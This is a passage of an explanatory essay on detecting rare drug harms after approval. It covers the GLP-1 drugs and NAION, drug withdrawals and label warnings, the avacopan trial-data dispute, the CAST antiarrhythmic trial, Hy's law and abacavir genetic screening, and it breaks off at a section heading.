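Suppose 30 children had a seizure in the 90 days after a vaccination, 12 of them in the first 10 days, the risk period. That is 1.2 seizures a day in the risk period and 18/80, or 0.225, a day afterwards, so the rate was 5.3 times as high in the risk period. If the vaccine had no effect, each seizure would have had a 1 in 9 chance of falling in the first 10 days, and 12 or more would have fallen there in only about 1 in 23,000 such studies.

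At the later rate, there would have been about two seizures in the first 10 days, so the vaccine seems to have caused about ten. To calculate the rate of harm, researchers also need to know how many children received the vaccine. If 500,000 did, the rate was about 2 seizures per 100,000 children.

A child's genes and family income are much the same in both periods, so they can't explain the difference. Researchers in several countries used this design to find the small risk of bowel obstruction from the newer rotavirus vaccines.

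However, the design can't remove differences that change over time. Many illnesses become more or less common as an infant grows or as winter approaches. Parents also tend to postpone a vaccination when a child is ill, so illness is unusually rare in the days just before vaccination. If researchers use those days as the comparison, they will exaggerate the risk after vaccination.

Self-controlled designs also work much better for sudden harms from brief treatments than for harms from drugs taken for years. Ophthalmology Breaking News' *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use Associated with Increased Risk of NAION* describes a study of older people with diabetes who developed an eye condition while taking GLP-1 drugs. The median time from first dose to diagnosis was 3.3 years. Over that time patients grow older and their diabetes may get worse, so comparing them with their earlier selves could easily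 mislead.

### NAION and the GLP-1 drugs

The eye condition is called *non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* (NAION). Blood flow to the optic nerve drops suddenly, and the patient loses some or all of the sight in one eye, often permanently. On 9 November 2026, the FDA ordered the makers of all GLP-1 drugs to warn of a "potential increased risk" of NAION (*MedWatch Alert*, 2026). There were 12 approved drugs in the class, according to BioSpace's *FDA orders class-wide GLP-1 label update*. One of them, Ozempic, had been on the American market for almost nine years.

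Spontaneous reports gave little warning. Pharmacy Business reports that Britain's regulator received only three reports suggestive of NAION between 2018 and August 2025. In New Zealand, Medsafe's *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists (dulaglutide, liraglutide, semaglutide, tirzepatide)* (2025) asked for reports of lasting vision loss, and one case of NAION was reported in nearly eight months of monitoring. The condition affects 2.3 to 10.2 per 100,000 people over 50 each year, so 500,000 people of that age would have 12 to 51 cases a year even without the drugs, and doctors had little reason to report them. The FDA found its own reports "challenging to interpret" because diabetes and obesity often come with other risk factors for NAION, according to PhillyVoice's *GLP-1 drugs must now carry warning labels* (2026).

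The FDA began its review after eye specialists published a study of nearly 17,000 clinic patients in 2024. DT Next's *Ozempic and other weight-loss drugs linked to rare but serious eye conditions* reports that NAION was four times as likely in patients taking semaglutide (the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy) for diabetes, and almost eight times as likely in those taking it for weight loss. But patients referred to an eye clinic are not typical users of the drug.

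The FDA then combined 126 randomized trials with 134,253 participants. According to Mint's *FDA flags potential vision loss risk linked to GLP-1 drugs*, there were ten probable cases among people on GLP-1 drugs (6.4 per 100,000 person-years) and five among the controls (3.8 per 100,000). The rate was 1.7 times as high with the drugs. If we treat all the trials as one, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.5 to 6.3, and even if the drugs didn't affect the risk, the drug group would have at least ten of the 15 cases about a quarter of the time. To detect a difference this small with 80% power, a trial would need about 1.2 million people in each arm for a year.

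Sentinel had far more patients, but its result depended on the comparison drug. Patorno, Desai and colleagues set out the protocol for a study of people with type 2 diabetes in *Risk of Non-arteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy (NAION)*. Mint reports 30 to 32 cases per 100,000 person-years with GLP-1 drugs, 31 with SGLT2 inhibitors and 26 with DPP-4 inhibitors, a third kind of diabetes drug. The FDA found an increased risk only when comparing GLP-1 drugs with DPP-4 inhibitors. GLP-1 drugs may cause about six extra cases per 100,000 person-years, or doctors may have given DPP-4 inhibitors to patients who were less likely to develop NAION.

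Other studies conflict as well:

- Gotkine (2025) describes a study of 14 databases, with 810,390 new users of semaglutide, that found a modest increase in risk.
- Of two American studies published in August 2025, one counted 35 cases with semaglutide or tirzepatide and 19 in the comparison group, while the other found no increase, according to DT Next.
- Choi and colleagues (2026) compared GLP-1 drugs with SGLT2 inhibitors and found that the risk was 1.34 to 1.46 times as high under strict definitions of NAION, according to epocrates.
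- U.S. Medicine's *Absolute Incidence Is Low, but Risk Is Significant* reports a doubled risk among American veterans who started semaglutide instead of an SGLT2 inhibitor.

Choi and colleagues found a relative risk close to 1 for four other eye conditions. If people on GLP-1 drugs had more NAION simply because they were in worse health or saw eye doctors more often, those conditions should have been more common among them too. This makes confounding less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some risk factors may matter more for NAION than for the others. Researchers who published an American study in July 2026 warned that unmeasured differences might explain their results, epocrates reports. Researchers have also found no mechanism, and Novo Nordisk told CBS News (*GLP-1 drugs, popular for weight loss, get FDA warning*) that the data do not establish cause and effect.

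A small increase seems more likely than none, but a fourfold one looks much too high. Armstrong's *EU Regulators Confirm Rare Vision Loss Risk for Novo's Semaglutide* reports European regulators' estimate that semaglutide about doubles the risk, to two cases per 10,000 patient-years. If so, the drug causes about one of those two cases, or 10 per 100,000 patient-years. The FDA's figures suggest 2.6 to 6 extra cases per 100,000. Nautilus' *A Physician Explains GLP-1s' Biggest Potential Side Effect* puts the number of American users at 30 million. If all of them took the drugs for a full year, the FDA's range would mean about 800 to 1,800 extra cases. For most patients, the benefits of treatment probably far outweigh this risk.

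The EMA's safety committee reached its conclusion about semaglutide in June 2025, 17 months before the FDA required its warning. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, issued its own notice between those dates, *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)* (2026).

### Studies that companies don't finish on time

When the FDA approves a drug despite doubts about its safety, it can require the company to study the drug further once it is on sale. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, an analysis of federal records for KFF Health News, reports that such studies of drugs and medical devices are often behind schedule or overdue. About four years after the drug avacopan was approved, the company had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients in a required safety study.

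Companies have less reason to hurry studies after approval. They are already selling the drug, so delay no longer costs them sales, and a safety study may bring bad news. Some delays have more innocent causes. Patients with a rare disease are hard to find, and few will accept a chance of receiving a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

Whatever the cause of the delay, patients keep taking the drug while the study is late. If a drug seriously harms 1 in 1,000 users a year and 50,000 people take it, each year of delay means about 50 more people are seriously harmed before doctors know the risk. Late studies also weaken the case for approving more drugs on a single trial, since Puranam and others rely on studies after approval to make up for the missing evidence.

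### The first users supply the evidence

Surveillance can detect a rare harm only after it has happened to someone. How many people are harmed before it is detected depends largely on how unusual the harm is. Five patients in Oslo were enough to make doctors suspect AstraZeneca's vaccine. If GLP-1 drugs raise the rate of NAION from 26 to 32 per 100,000, researchers would need almost 1.3 million patient-years on the drugs, and as many on the alternative, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. By then the drugs would have caused about 75 cases.

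The first users of a newly approved drug bear the risk of rare harms, and later patients benefit from what is learned. Trial participants have agreed to take part in research, and staff check on them regularly, but someone who fills a prescription usually knows only that the regulator has approved the drug. Even so, delaying approval until every rare harm was known would often be worse. It would have left millions of people without a vaccine during a pandemic.

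People harmed by a drug may never be able to prove it. PhillyVoice reports that people have filed nearly 100 lawsuits over NAION in New Jersey since 2025. If the rates of 32 and 26 reflect the drugs' true effect, GLP-1 drugs caused about 6 of every 32 cases among their users, and nobody can tell which ones. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 31 court cases about toxic products, which found that judges seemed to refer more often to a relative risk above 2. Above that level, a user's illness more likely than not came from the drug, but here the relative risk is only about 1.2.

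## Withdrawing or restricting a drug when a rare harm appears

When a drug on the market turns out to cause a serious harm, regulators usually add a warning and let doctors keep prescribing it. Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years, and found that 32% had at least one new safety event (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The FDA added 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US label, and issued 59 safety communications, but only three products left the market. The new risks emerged four years after approval on average, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*.

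*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them (69%). That share is higher than in Downing and colleagues' earlier count, but for 33 of the 36 drugs the action included an addition to the label's ordinary warnings, which the earlier count left out. Only six of the drugs received a boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

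Counts of withdrawals and restrictions measure how often regulators acted, not how much harm the drugs caused, so a regulator that ignored every report of harm would have a count of zero.

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified 462 prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn in at least one country because of a suspected harm, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason (81 products), and deaths were among the reasons for 114 withdrawals. The best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports for 330 of the products and randomized trials for only 27.

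One would expect this if most of these harms were too rare for trials to detect. It also reflects how little other evidence there was in earlier decades. Case reports were the basis for withdrawing 85% of the products launched in the 1950s, but only 9 of the 26 launched from 2000 to 2008.

For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was three years. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a product can be worth its risks where the disease is deadlier, as with RotaShield. But Onakpoya and colleagues found the fewest withdrawals per country in Africa, where few governments have good systems for monitoring drugs. Some patients there probably kept taking drugs that other countries had withdrawn for good reason.

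### Could the trials have caught these harms?

For four drugs that had serious safety problems after approval, the table gives the chance, (1 − *p*)^*n*, that nobody in the trials would have suffered the harm. The numbers are rounded.

| Drug | People who took it in trials | Harm | Later estimate of the rate | Chance of no case in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felbamate, for epilepsy | 1,300 | Aplastic anaemia | 1 in 7,900 | 85% |
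| Bromfenac, for pain | 2,500 | Liver failure | 1 in 10,000 | 78% |
| Troglitazone, for type 2 diabetes | 2,500 | Liver failure | 1 in 10,000 | 78% |
| Natalizumab, for multiple sclerosis | 3,000 | A brain infection | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

The two rates for liver failure are rough estimates. About 1.9 million Americans took troglitazone, and the FDA received reports of 94 cases of liver failure, or 1 in 20,000. The true rate was 1 in 10,000 if doctors reported half of the cases, and 1 in 2,000 if they reported a tenth. At 1 in 2,000, the chance of no case in the trials falls to 29%. The rate for bromfenac is closer to a guess, because nobody knows how many people took it for long enough to be at risk.

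Felbamate is a clear example of a drug whose harm was too rare for its trials to detect. The FDA approved it in 1993, and more than 100,000 Americans took it within about a year. By August 1994 doctors had reported about ten cases of aplastic anaemia, a potentially fatal disease in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. The disease normally affects about two people per million a year, so about 0.2 cases would be expected among 100,000 people in a year without the drug. The FDA and the manufacturer, Carter-Wallace, urged doctors to take most patients off it.

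Kaufman and colleagues (1997) later examined the case reports and estimated a rate of 127 per million, with a plausible range of 27 to 209. Across that range, the chance that no cases would appear in the trials was 76% to 97%. At 127 per million, the company would have needed to give felbamate to about 24,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The anaemia also took 5 to 30 weeks to appear, so trial participants who took the drug for only a month provided little information about it.

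### Troglitazone's warning sign

Troglitazone's trials probably couldn't have revealed liver failure either, but they did show signs of liver damage. Damaged liver cells release an enzyme called ALT into the blood. In the trials, ALT rose to more than three times the upper limit of normal in 1.9% of patients on troglitazone, compared with 0.6% on placebo. Two patients on the drug developed jaundice.

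The FDA approved troglitazone in January 1997, and reports of liver failure followed within months. The company selling it in Britain withdrew it there that December. It stayed on the US market until March 2000, while the FDA and the manufacturer repeatedly strengthened the label's advice on testing patients' liver enzymes.

Raised enzymes do not always lead to liver failure, so the trials alone may not have justified keeping troglitazone off the market. But they did justify a larger safety study, or at least a slower launch. The 78% chance in the table makes the trials look blameless only because it covers liver failures and not the milder injuries that came before them.

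### Bromfenac outside its ten-day limit

The FDA approved the painkiller bromfenac in July 1997 for use of up to ten days. It set this limit partly because liver enzymes had risen more often in patients who took the drug for longer. No one in the trials had liver failure. Once the drug was on sale, some doctors and patients ignored the limit.

In February 1998 the FDA and the manufacturer, Wyeth-Ayerst, added a boxed warning against taking bromfenac for more than ten days. The warning did not work, and the company withdrew the drug that June, less than a year after approval. By then there had been reports of four deaths and eight liver transplants. All but one of these patients had taken the drug for more than ten days, and the exception already had serious liver disease.

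So the 2,500 people in the table are the wrong denominator. If 800 of them had taken bromfenac for long enough to be at risk, the chance of seeing no liver failure would have been 92%, not 78%. Even a much larger trial of ten-day treatment might have found no cases, because the drug may well have been safe enough when people followed the label. The FDA correctly saw the danger of longer use but overestimated how much a label would change what people did.

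### Natalizumab's missed case

The FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis in November 2004. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because patients in a trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a disease in which a virus that many healthy people carry destroys brain tissue. PML often leaves survivors severely disabled, and it hardly ever occurs in people whose immune systems work normally.

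The trials were large enough to detect this harm, and one case had occurred before approval. A patient in a trial of natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, died in 2003, and doctors diagnosed a brain tumour. They recognized the disease as PML only when they re-examined the tissue after hearing about the other cases.

Yousry and colleagues (2006) then reviewed 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials for an average of about 18 months. They found no confirmed cases beyond these three, giving a rate of about 1 in 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000). The 5% in the table is only a rough guide because it depends on this estimate, which comes from the same trials. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, the chance of no case would have been 55%.

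### Choosing between withdrawal, restriction and warning

Regulators can add a warning to the label, rule out the drug for certain patients, write to doctors, limit who may prescribe it, or take it off the market. They mainly consider how much the drug helps, whether patients have a good alternative, and whether anything short of withdrawal would prevent the harm.

A warning prevents harm only if doctors follow it and following it works. With troglitazone, neither was true. An FDA study found that fewer than 5% of patients had all the recommended liver tests by their third month on the drug. Even perfect testing would have missed some cases, because in some patients the liver went from normal to irreversibly damaged in less than a month, the interval between tests. By 2000 there were also two similar drugs that seemed easier on the liver, so patients lost little when troglitazone went. (One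 of them was rosiglitazone, which later came under suspicion of causing heart attacks.)

Patients with pain also had many alternatives to bromfenac, whereas some people with severe epilepsy had no good alternative to felbamate, and their seizures could be dangerous. The FDA therefore kept felbamate on the market with a boxed warning, for patients whose epilepsy was severe enough to justify the risk. Blood tests can catch some cases of aplastic anaemia early but do not reliably prevent it, so the warning reduces harm mostly by limiting how many people take the drug.

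Natalizumab returned to the market in June 2006 because it worked unusually well. In its main trial, 17% of multiple sclerosis patients on natalizumab had a lasting increase in disability after two years, compared with 29% on placebo. The drug therefore spared about 120 of every 1,000 patients that decline, while about one in 1,000 developed PML, and many patients wanted to take that risk.

The FDA allowed natalizumab to return only under a programme called TOUCH, which required doctors, infusion centres and patients to register. Before each monthly infusion, a nurse used a checklist to look for possible early symptoms of PML. Doctors also had to check on patients regularly and report what they found. The label advised against combining natalizumab with other drugs that suppress the immune system.

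This did not get rid of PML. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients worldwide, or 2.1 per 1,000, about twice the original estimate, partly because people were taking the drug for longer. With that many cases, researchers could identify which patients were at greatest risk. The rate was 11.1 per 1,000 among those who had antibodies to the virus, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and had been on natalizumab for two to four years. It was at most 0.09 per 1,000 among patients without antibodies, so many patients could now learn from a blood test that their risk was very low.

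A programme like TOUCH is expensive and makes a drug harder to get. It would have been hard to justify for a painkiller such as bromfenac, because patients could take ibuprofen instead.

### Avacopan's liver injuries

Avacopan (Tavneos), the drug with the unfinished safety study, treats ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the blood vessels. Doctors usually control the disease with steroids and other drugs that suppress the immune system, and avacopan was meant to reduce the need for steroids, which have serious side effects. The FDA approved avacopan in October 2021 based on one pivotal trial, ADVOCATE. The developer, ChemoCentryx, randomly assigned 331 patients to avacopan or the steroid prednisone, so only about 166 took avacopan. Amgen bought ChemoCentryx in 2022.

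FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) lists 76 cases of liver injury that reviewers linked to avacopan in reports up to October 2024. Of these patients, 54 went to hospital and eight died. The reviewers thought avacopan was the probable cause in four cases and a possible cause in the other 72. Many patients with vasculitis take other drugs that can damage the liver, such as methotrexate, so avacopan may not have caused all 76 cases.

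However, seven of the patients had *vanishing bile duct syndrome*, in which the small ducts that carry bile out of the liver disappear. The syndrome is so rare that seven cases are hard to dismiss. In April 2026 it emerged that 20 patients in Japan had died after taking avacopan, most from causes related to the syndrome, according to BioSpace's *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*.

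In 2021, the FDA's reviewers regarded liver damage as a key risk, but they did not expect this syndrome. Even if none of the 166 patients on avacopan had it, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 55 by the rule of three. If it affected 1 patient in 1,000, there was an 85% chance that no cases would occur among those 166 patients.

The safety study that the FDA required would not do much better, even if the company enrolled all 300 planned patients instead of the 21 it had at the last count. If all 300 took avacopan and none developed the syndrome, the upper limit on its rate would still be 1 in 100. The study could show how often avacopan causes milder liver injuries, but it would probably miss the deadliest one.

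Amgen (2026) replies that more than 8,000 Americans have taken avacopan, and that nobody has observed vanishing bile duct syndrome in a US patient. If doctors recognized and reported every case, this would put the upper limit on the US rate at about 1 in 2,700. That is a large assumption, because confirming the syndrome usually takes a liver biopsy and many doctors do not report suspected reactions. Japanese patients may also be more vulnerable than American ones, in which case the American figures would provide little reassurance about their risk.

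### The dispute over the trial data

The FDA's case for withdrawing avacopan is based on what ChemoCentryx did with the results of the ADVOCATE trial, not on the liver injuries. BioSpace's article says the FDA first asked Amgen to withdraw the drug because of liver toxicity, but an earlier BioSpace report, *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*, attributes that request to concerns about the trial data.

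In ADVOCATE, a committee judged whether each patient's disease was in remission without knowing which drug the patient was taking. On 5 November 2019, the contractor running the database locked it and revealed the drug assignments to some ChemoCentryx staff. The trial had failed to show that avacopan was significantly better than prednisone at keeping patients in remission for a year (p = 0.1025).

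Two employees who had seen the results then picked nine patients for a second judgement, six on avacopan and three on prednisone. An expert who did not know the assignments reclassified five of the six avacopan patients as in sustained remission. His decisions about the three prednisone patients could not affect the one-year result, because those patients already counted as failures for other reasons. ChemoCentryx locked the database again on 20 November, repeated the analysis and got a p-value of 0.0132. It submitted only the second result, and told the FDA that the database had been locked on 20 November without mentioning the earlier lock.

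The FDA learned of this in 2025, from an expert's report in a lawsuit by ChemoCentryx shareholders. Amgen confirmed the main facts but argued that the second judgement had corrected genuine errors. The FDA's best evidence against Amgen's argument concerns one of the five patients. Before seeing the results, one of the two employees had listed this patient as a failure because of missing data, but after seeing them he asked for the patient to be judged again.

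Even if Amgen is right that all five corrections were accurate, the result could still be biased. If the committee had wrongly recorded ten remissions as failures in each arm, the errors would cancel out. Correcting five of them in the avacopan arm alone would then raise its remission rate by about 3 percentage points. Blinding the expert doesn't prevent this, because the employees who chose the patients were not blinded. They probably wouldn't have looked for errors if the first result had been positive.

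Staff who can choose which patients to re-examine can distort a trial of any size, so a larger trial would not have prevented this. The 166 patients were also too few to reveal the rare liver injury, even if the data had been handled honestly.

### Amgen's defence and the regulators' decisions

Amgen paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess all the ADVOCATE patients without knowing who had taken which drug. BioSpace reports that the new analysis found avacopan worked as well as prednisone but did not show that it was superior. Steroid use fell by 81% on average in the avacopan arm and by 56% in the prednisone arm. Amgen also cites 71 studies from ordinary medical practice, covering more than 2,200 patients.

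If avacopan controls the disease equally well with fewer steroids, many patients would benefit. But the FDA told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that it would not consider approval unless avacopan was superior to the control treatment on sustained remission. The agency also rejects further analysis of ADVOCATE, because a company that can keep re-judging the same patients will eventually get a good result by luck. That objection applies less to a single blinded review of all the patients than to the choice of nine patients in 2019. But Duke's result does not restore the finding that the approval depended on.

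As Amgen stresses, the FDA is not proposing to withdraw avacopan on safety grounds. The liver injuries still matter, because the FDA argues that the drug has no known benefit left to outweigh them. A programme like TOUCH would not solve this problem. Natalizumab's benefit was well established, so the FDA only had to reduce its risk, but avacopan's benefit is in dispute.

Amgen refused the FDA's request to withdraw the drug in January 2026, and the agency formally proposed withdrawal in April. In June the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the main article about the trial at the request of two of its authors, who had not known about the second judgement. The European Union revoked the drug's authorization in early August. *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that European regulators found serious breaches in how the company ran the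 trial. Japan kept the drug on sale but required new warnings about liver damage and death.

In September, Britain stopped new patients from starting avacopan. According to BioSpace's *Tavneos no longer available for new patients in UK*, people already taking it have until 1 March 2027 to switch to other treatments. This seems a sensible way to end sales, because stopping treatment suddenly could cause relapses in patients who are doing well.

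In the United States, Amgen has asked for a hearing, and the FDA had made no final decision by late October. UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US* reports that Amgen now concedes that ChemoCentryx did not disclose the second judgement, and that Amgen says it would not have acted that way. The FDA argues that if the drug stays on the market, other companies will learn that they can deceive the agency and then ask for another chance. But the patients taking avacopan did nothing wrong, and some of them say they do much better on it than they did on steroids.

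The delayed safety study was also supposed to collect evidence about whether avacopan works. If the company had enrolled the 300 patients on time, the FDA might now have some evidence of benefit that did not come from ADVOCATE.

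## Using knowledge of mechanism alongside trial results

Felbamate's trials were too small to reveal that it could destroy bone marrow. Knowing how a drug acts in the body can sometimes make up for a trial's small size. But doctors who rely on such knowledge without testing it can do great harm, as they did with two heart drugs in the 1980s.

### Drugs that corrected heart rhythms and killed patients

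After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start early in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors thought an early beat could set off a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this theory. Patients first tried the drugs without blinding, and the researchers randomized only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had qualified. Every patient who entered the comparison with placebo had therefore already responded to a drug as the theory required. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the deaths over an average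 of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about 48 of every 1,000 patients. Doctors in ordinary practice could hardly have noticed that the drugs were responsible, since heart disease kills such patients too.

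Doctors had been treating the extra beats as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients. A surrogate can predict deaths well and still be a bad guide to a drug's effects. The extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would help nobody. Or they may have caused some deaths, while the drugs caused more deaths in another way. For example, if suppressing the beats saved 10 patients in every 1,000, the drugs must have killed 58 others to produce a net 48 extra deaths.

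Echt and colleagues could not explain the deaths. Dangerous but nonfatal heart rhythms and new heart attacks were about equally common in both arms, so monitoring nonfatal events would have given little warning. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers then continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, and tried to recruit patients at higher risk. They stopped this part of the trial early too. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

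Surrogates sometimes predict clinical benefits correctly. Regulators approved metformin for its effect on blood sugar and ezetimibe for its effect on cholesterol. Both drugs also prevent heart attacks, but it took trials that counted heart attacks to show this.

### A commoner sign of a rare harm

Most drugs that companies have withdrawn for liver damage caused death or a liver transplant in no more than 1 in 10,000 patients, so their trials rarely included a case. Milder liver injuries are much more common, but many are not a sign that a drug will cause serious harm. The Alzheimer's drug tacrine raises liver enzymes in the blood in up to half of patients. Yet it does not cause liver failure, according to FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009).

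A better warning sign is a build-up of bilirubin, the yellow waste product that causes jaundice. A healthy liver can remove far more bilirubin than it needs to. By the time a drug has damaged enough liver cells for bilirubin to build up, the injury is so extensive that some patients won't recover. Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist, observed that 10% to 50% of patients with this kind of jaundice died. Regulators call the resulting rule *Hy's law*. A patient in a trial counts as a Hy's law case if:

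- liver enzymes rise to at least three times the upper limit of normal, and bilirubin to more than twice its limit
- blocked bile flow does not explain the high bilirubin
- nothing else does either, such as viral hepatitis or another drug

The drug must also raise liver enzymes more often than the control treatment does.

The FDA estimates that liver failure leading to death or a transplant is about a tenth as common as Hy's law cases. In large studies in Spain and Sweden, about 10% of patients with jaundice or high bilirubin from drug injuries died or needed a transplant. If none of *n* people in a trial is a Hy's law case, the upper limit on the rate of liver failure is therefore about

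0.1 × 3/*n* = 0.3/*n*

With 3,000 people, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Without Hy's law, researchers would need 30,000 people to get the same limit.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 patients. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including a case of liver failure, but a 95% chance of including at least one Hy's law case and an 80% chance of at least two. The FDA considers one Hy's law case worrying and two highly predictive of severe liver injury.

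| Drug | Hy's law cases in trials | Implied rate of liver failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol, for high blood pressure | 2 in about 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | The FDA did not approve it. A study in Portugal found fatal liver injury |
| Bromfenac, for pain | 2 in 1,195 | 1 in 6,000 | The FDA approved it for short-term use. A later estimate of the rate was about 1 in 10,000 |
| Ximelagatran, to prevent clots | 13 in about 7,000 | 1 in 5,000 | At least one trial patient died of liver damage. The drug never reached the US market |

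The two patients with jaundice in troglitazone's trials were a similar warning.

These estimates are rough. Even if the true ratio is exactly a tenth, bromfenac's two cases are consistent with anything from 1 liver failure in 1,700 patients to 1 in 49,000. If half of Hy's law cases led to liver failure, as in Zimmerman's worst figures, a trial of 3,000 people with no Hy's law cases would lower the upper limit on the rate of liver failure only to 1 in 2,000. The FDA chose these drugs to illustrate the rule, so they can't show how often it raises false alarms. After a single case in the trials of tasosartan, another blood pressure drug, the agency asked for much larger trials. The drug was never developed further, and nobody knows whether it was dangerous.

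The one-in-ten ratio comes from counting patients who took other drugs. Knowledge of mechanism gives researchers a reason to apply that ratio to a new drug, because a liver that can no longer remove bilirubin is seriously impaired, whatever injured it.

In *Comments on FDA Draft Guidance for Industry*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Barbehenn and Wolfe claim that there will be "no excuse" for liver damage to emerge after approval if trials are large enough and companies follow the guidance. This is too optimistic for trials of the usual size. If 1,500 people take a drug that destroys the liver of 1 in 10,000, there is a 22% chance that the trial will have no Hy's law cases.

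Some drugs also damage the liver in ways that the rule does not cover. The rule excludes patients with blocked bile flow, so it is a poor guide to the bile duct injuries linked to avacopan. Fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, caused only modest liver injury at first, but over several months it disabled the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and patients' organs failed.

Researchers must also rule out other causes. Senior, who worked on drug safety at the FDA, stresses that this requires information about the patient's illness and treatment as well as blood tests. In the ximelagatran trials, 37 patients had high enzymes and high bilirubin, but only 13 of these cases clearly had no other explanation.

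### Finding out who is at risk

Some drug harms affect only people with a particular gene or infection, and doctors who know this can avoid giving those people the drug. The HIV drug abacavir seemed to cause an allergic reaction, with symptoms such as fever and rash, in 5% to 8% of patients, and taking it again after a reaction could be fatal. In 2002 two research groups independently found that patients who had the reaction were much more likely to carry an immune gene variant called HLA-B\*5701. The gene makes a protein that displays fragments of other proteins on the surface of cells, where immune cells inspect them. Researchers later worked out that abacavir changes which fragments the variant's protein displays, so immune cells attack healthy tissue.

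*HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports PREDICT-1, a trial funded by abacavir's maker, GlaxoSmithKline. The researchers randomly assigned 1,956 patients to two groups. They tested one group for HLA-B\*5701 before treatment and did not give abacavir to carriers, and they gave the other group abacavir without testing them first. Doctors diagnosed hypersensitivity reactions in 3.4% of the patients who took abacavir after screening and 7.8% of those who took it without screening. The symptoms resemble those of infections and reactions to other drugs, so the researchers also used a skin patch test to confirm the diagnoses. They confirmed 23 reactions among 842 unscreened patients and none among 802 screened patients.

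All 23 patients carried the variant. Across both arms, about 1,600 people without it took abacavir and none had a confirmed reaction, so by the rule of three the upper limit on their reaction rate is about 1 in 530. The laboratory evidence that the reaction depends on the variant is a good reason to think the true rate is much lower. Later experience supports this, as ASHM, a professional body for HIV medicine in Australia, reports that the reaction has disappeared in developed countries that follow the guidelines on screening introduced in 2008.

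Screening also denies abacavir to some people who could safely take it, since only 23 of the 48 carriers in the unscreened arm had a confirmed reaction. Mallal and colleagues estimate that testing 100 patients prevents about four diagnoses of the reaction and keeps the drug from two people who would have tolerated it.

The researchers could test screening in a trial because the reaction was common. If screening eliminates a reaction that affects 2.7% of patients, a two-arm trial needs about 280 people per arm to detect the difference. For a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000, it needs about 78,500 per arm. Doctors who screen for rarer reactions therefore usually have to rely on knowledge of the mechanism and on studies of patients who have already had the reaction. With natalizumab, for example, researchers knew that a virus causes the brain infection, so they compared patients who had antibodies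 to that virus with patients who did not.

### Deciding which harms to look for

Knowledge of mechanism can also help researchers decide which differences between trial arms to take seriously. It gave them a reason to suspect that rofecoxib caused heart attacks. In 1999, the year before the VIGOR trial appeared, Catella-Lawson and colleagues reported that the drug reduced volunteers' production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots.

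Bayes' theorem shows how much this kind of finding can matter. Suppose a trial result is 50 times as likely if a drug causes heart attacks as it is if the drug doesn't. If the chance that the drug causes them was 1 in 200 before the trial, the result raises it to about 20%. If laboratory findings had already raised that chance to 1 in 4, the trial result raises it to about 94%.

However, people can often find a plausible mechanism for either side of an argument. The theory that naproxen protected the heart rested on a known effect on clotting, and it helped people dismiss the heart attacks in VIGOR. Researchers who look only for harms they can explain will also miss some, such as the bowel obstructions that RotaShield caused.

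### How much weight should mechanism carry?

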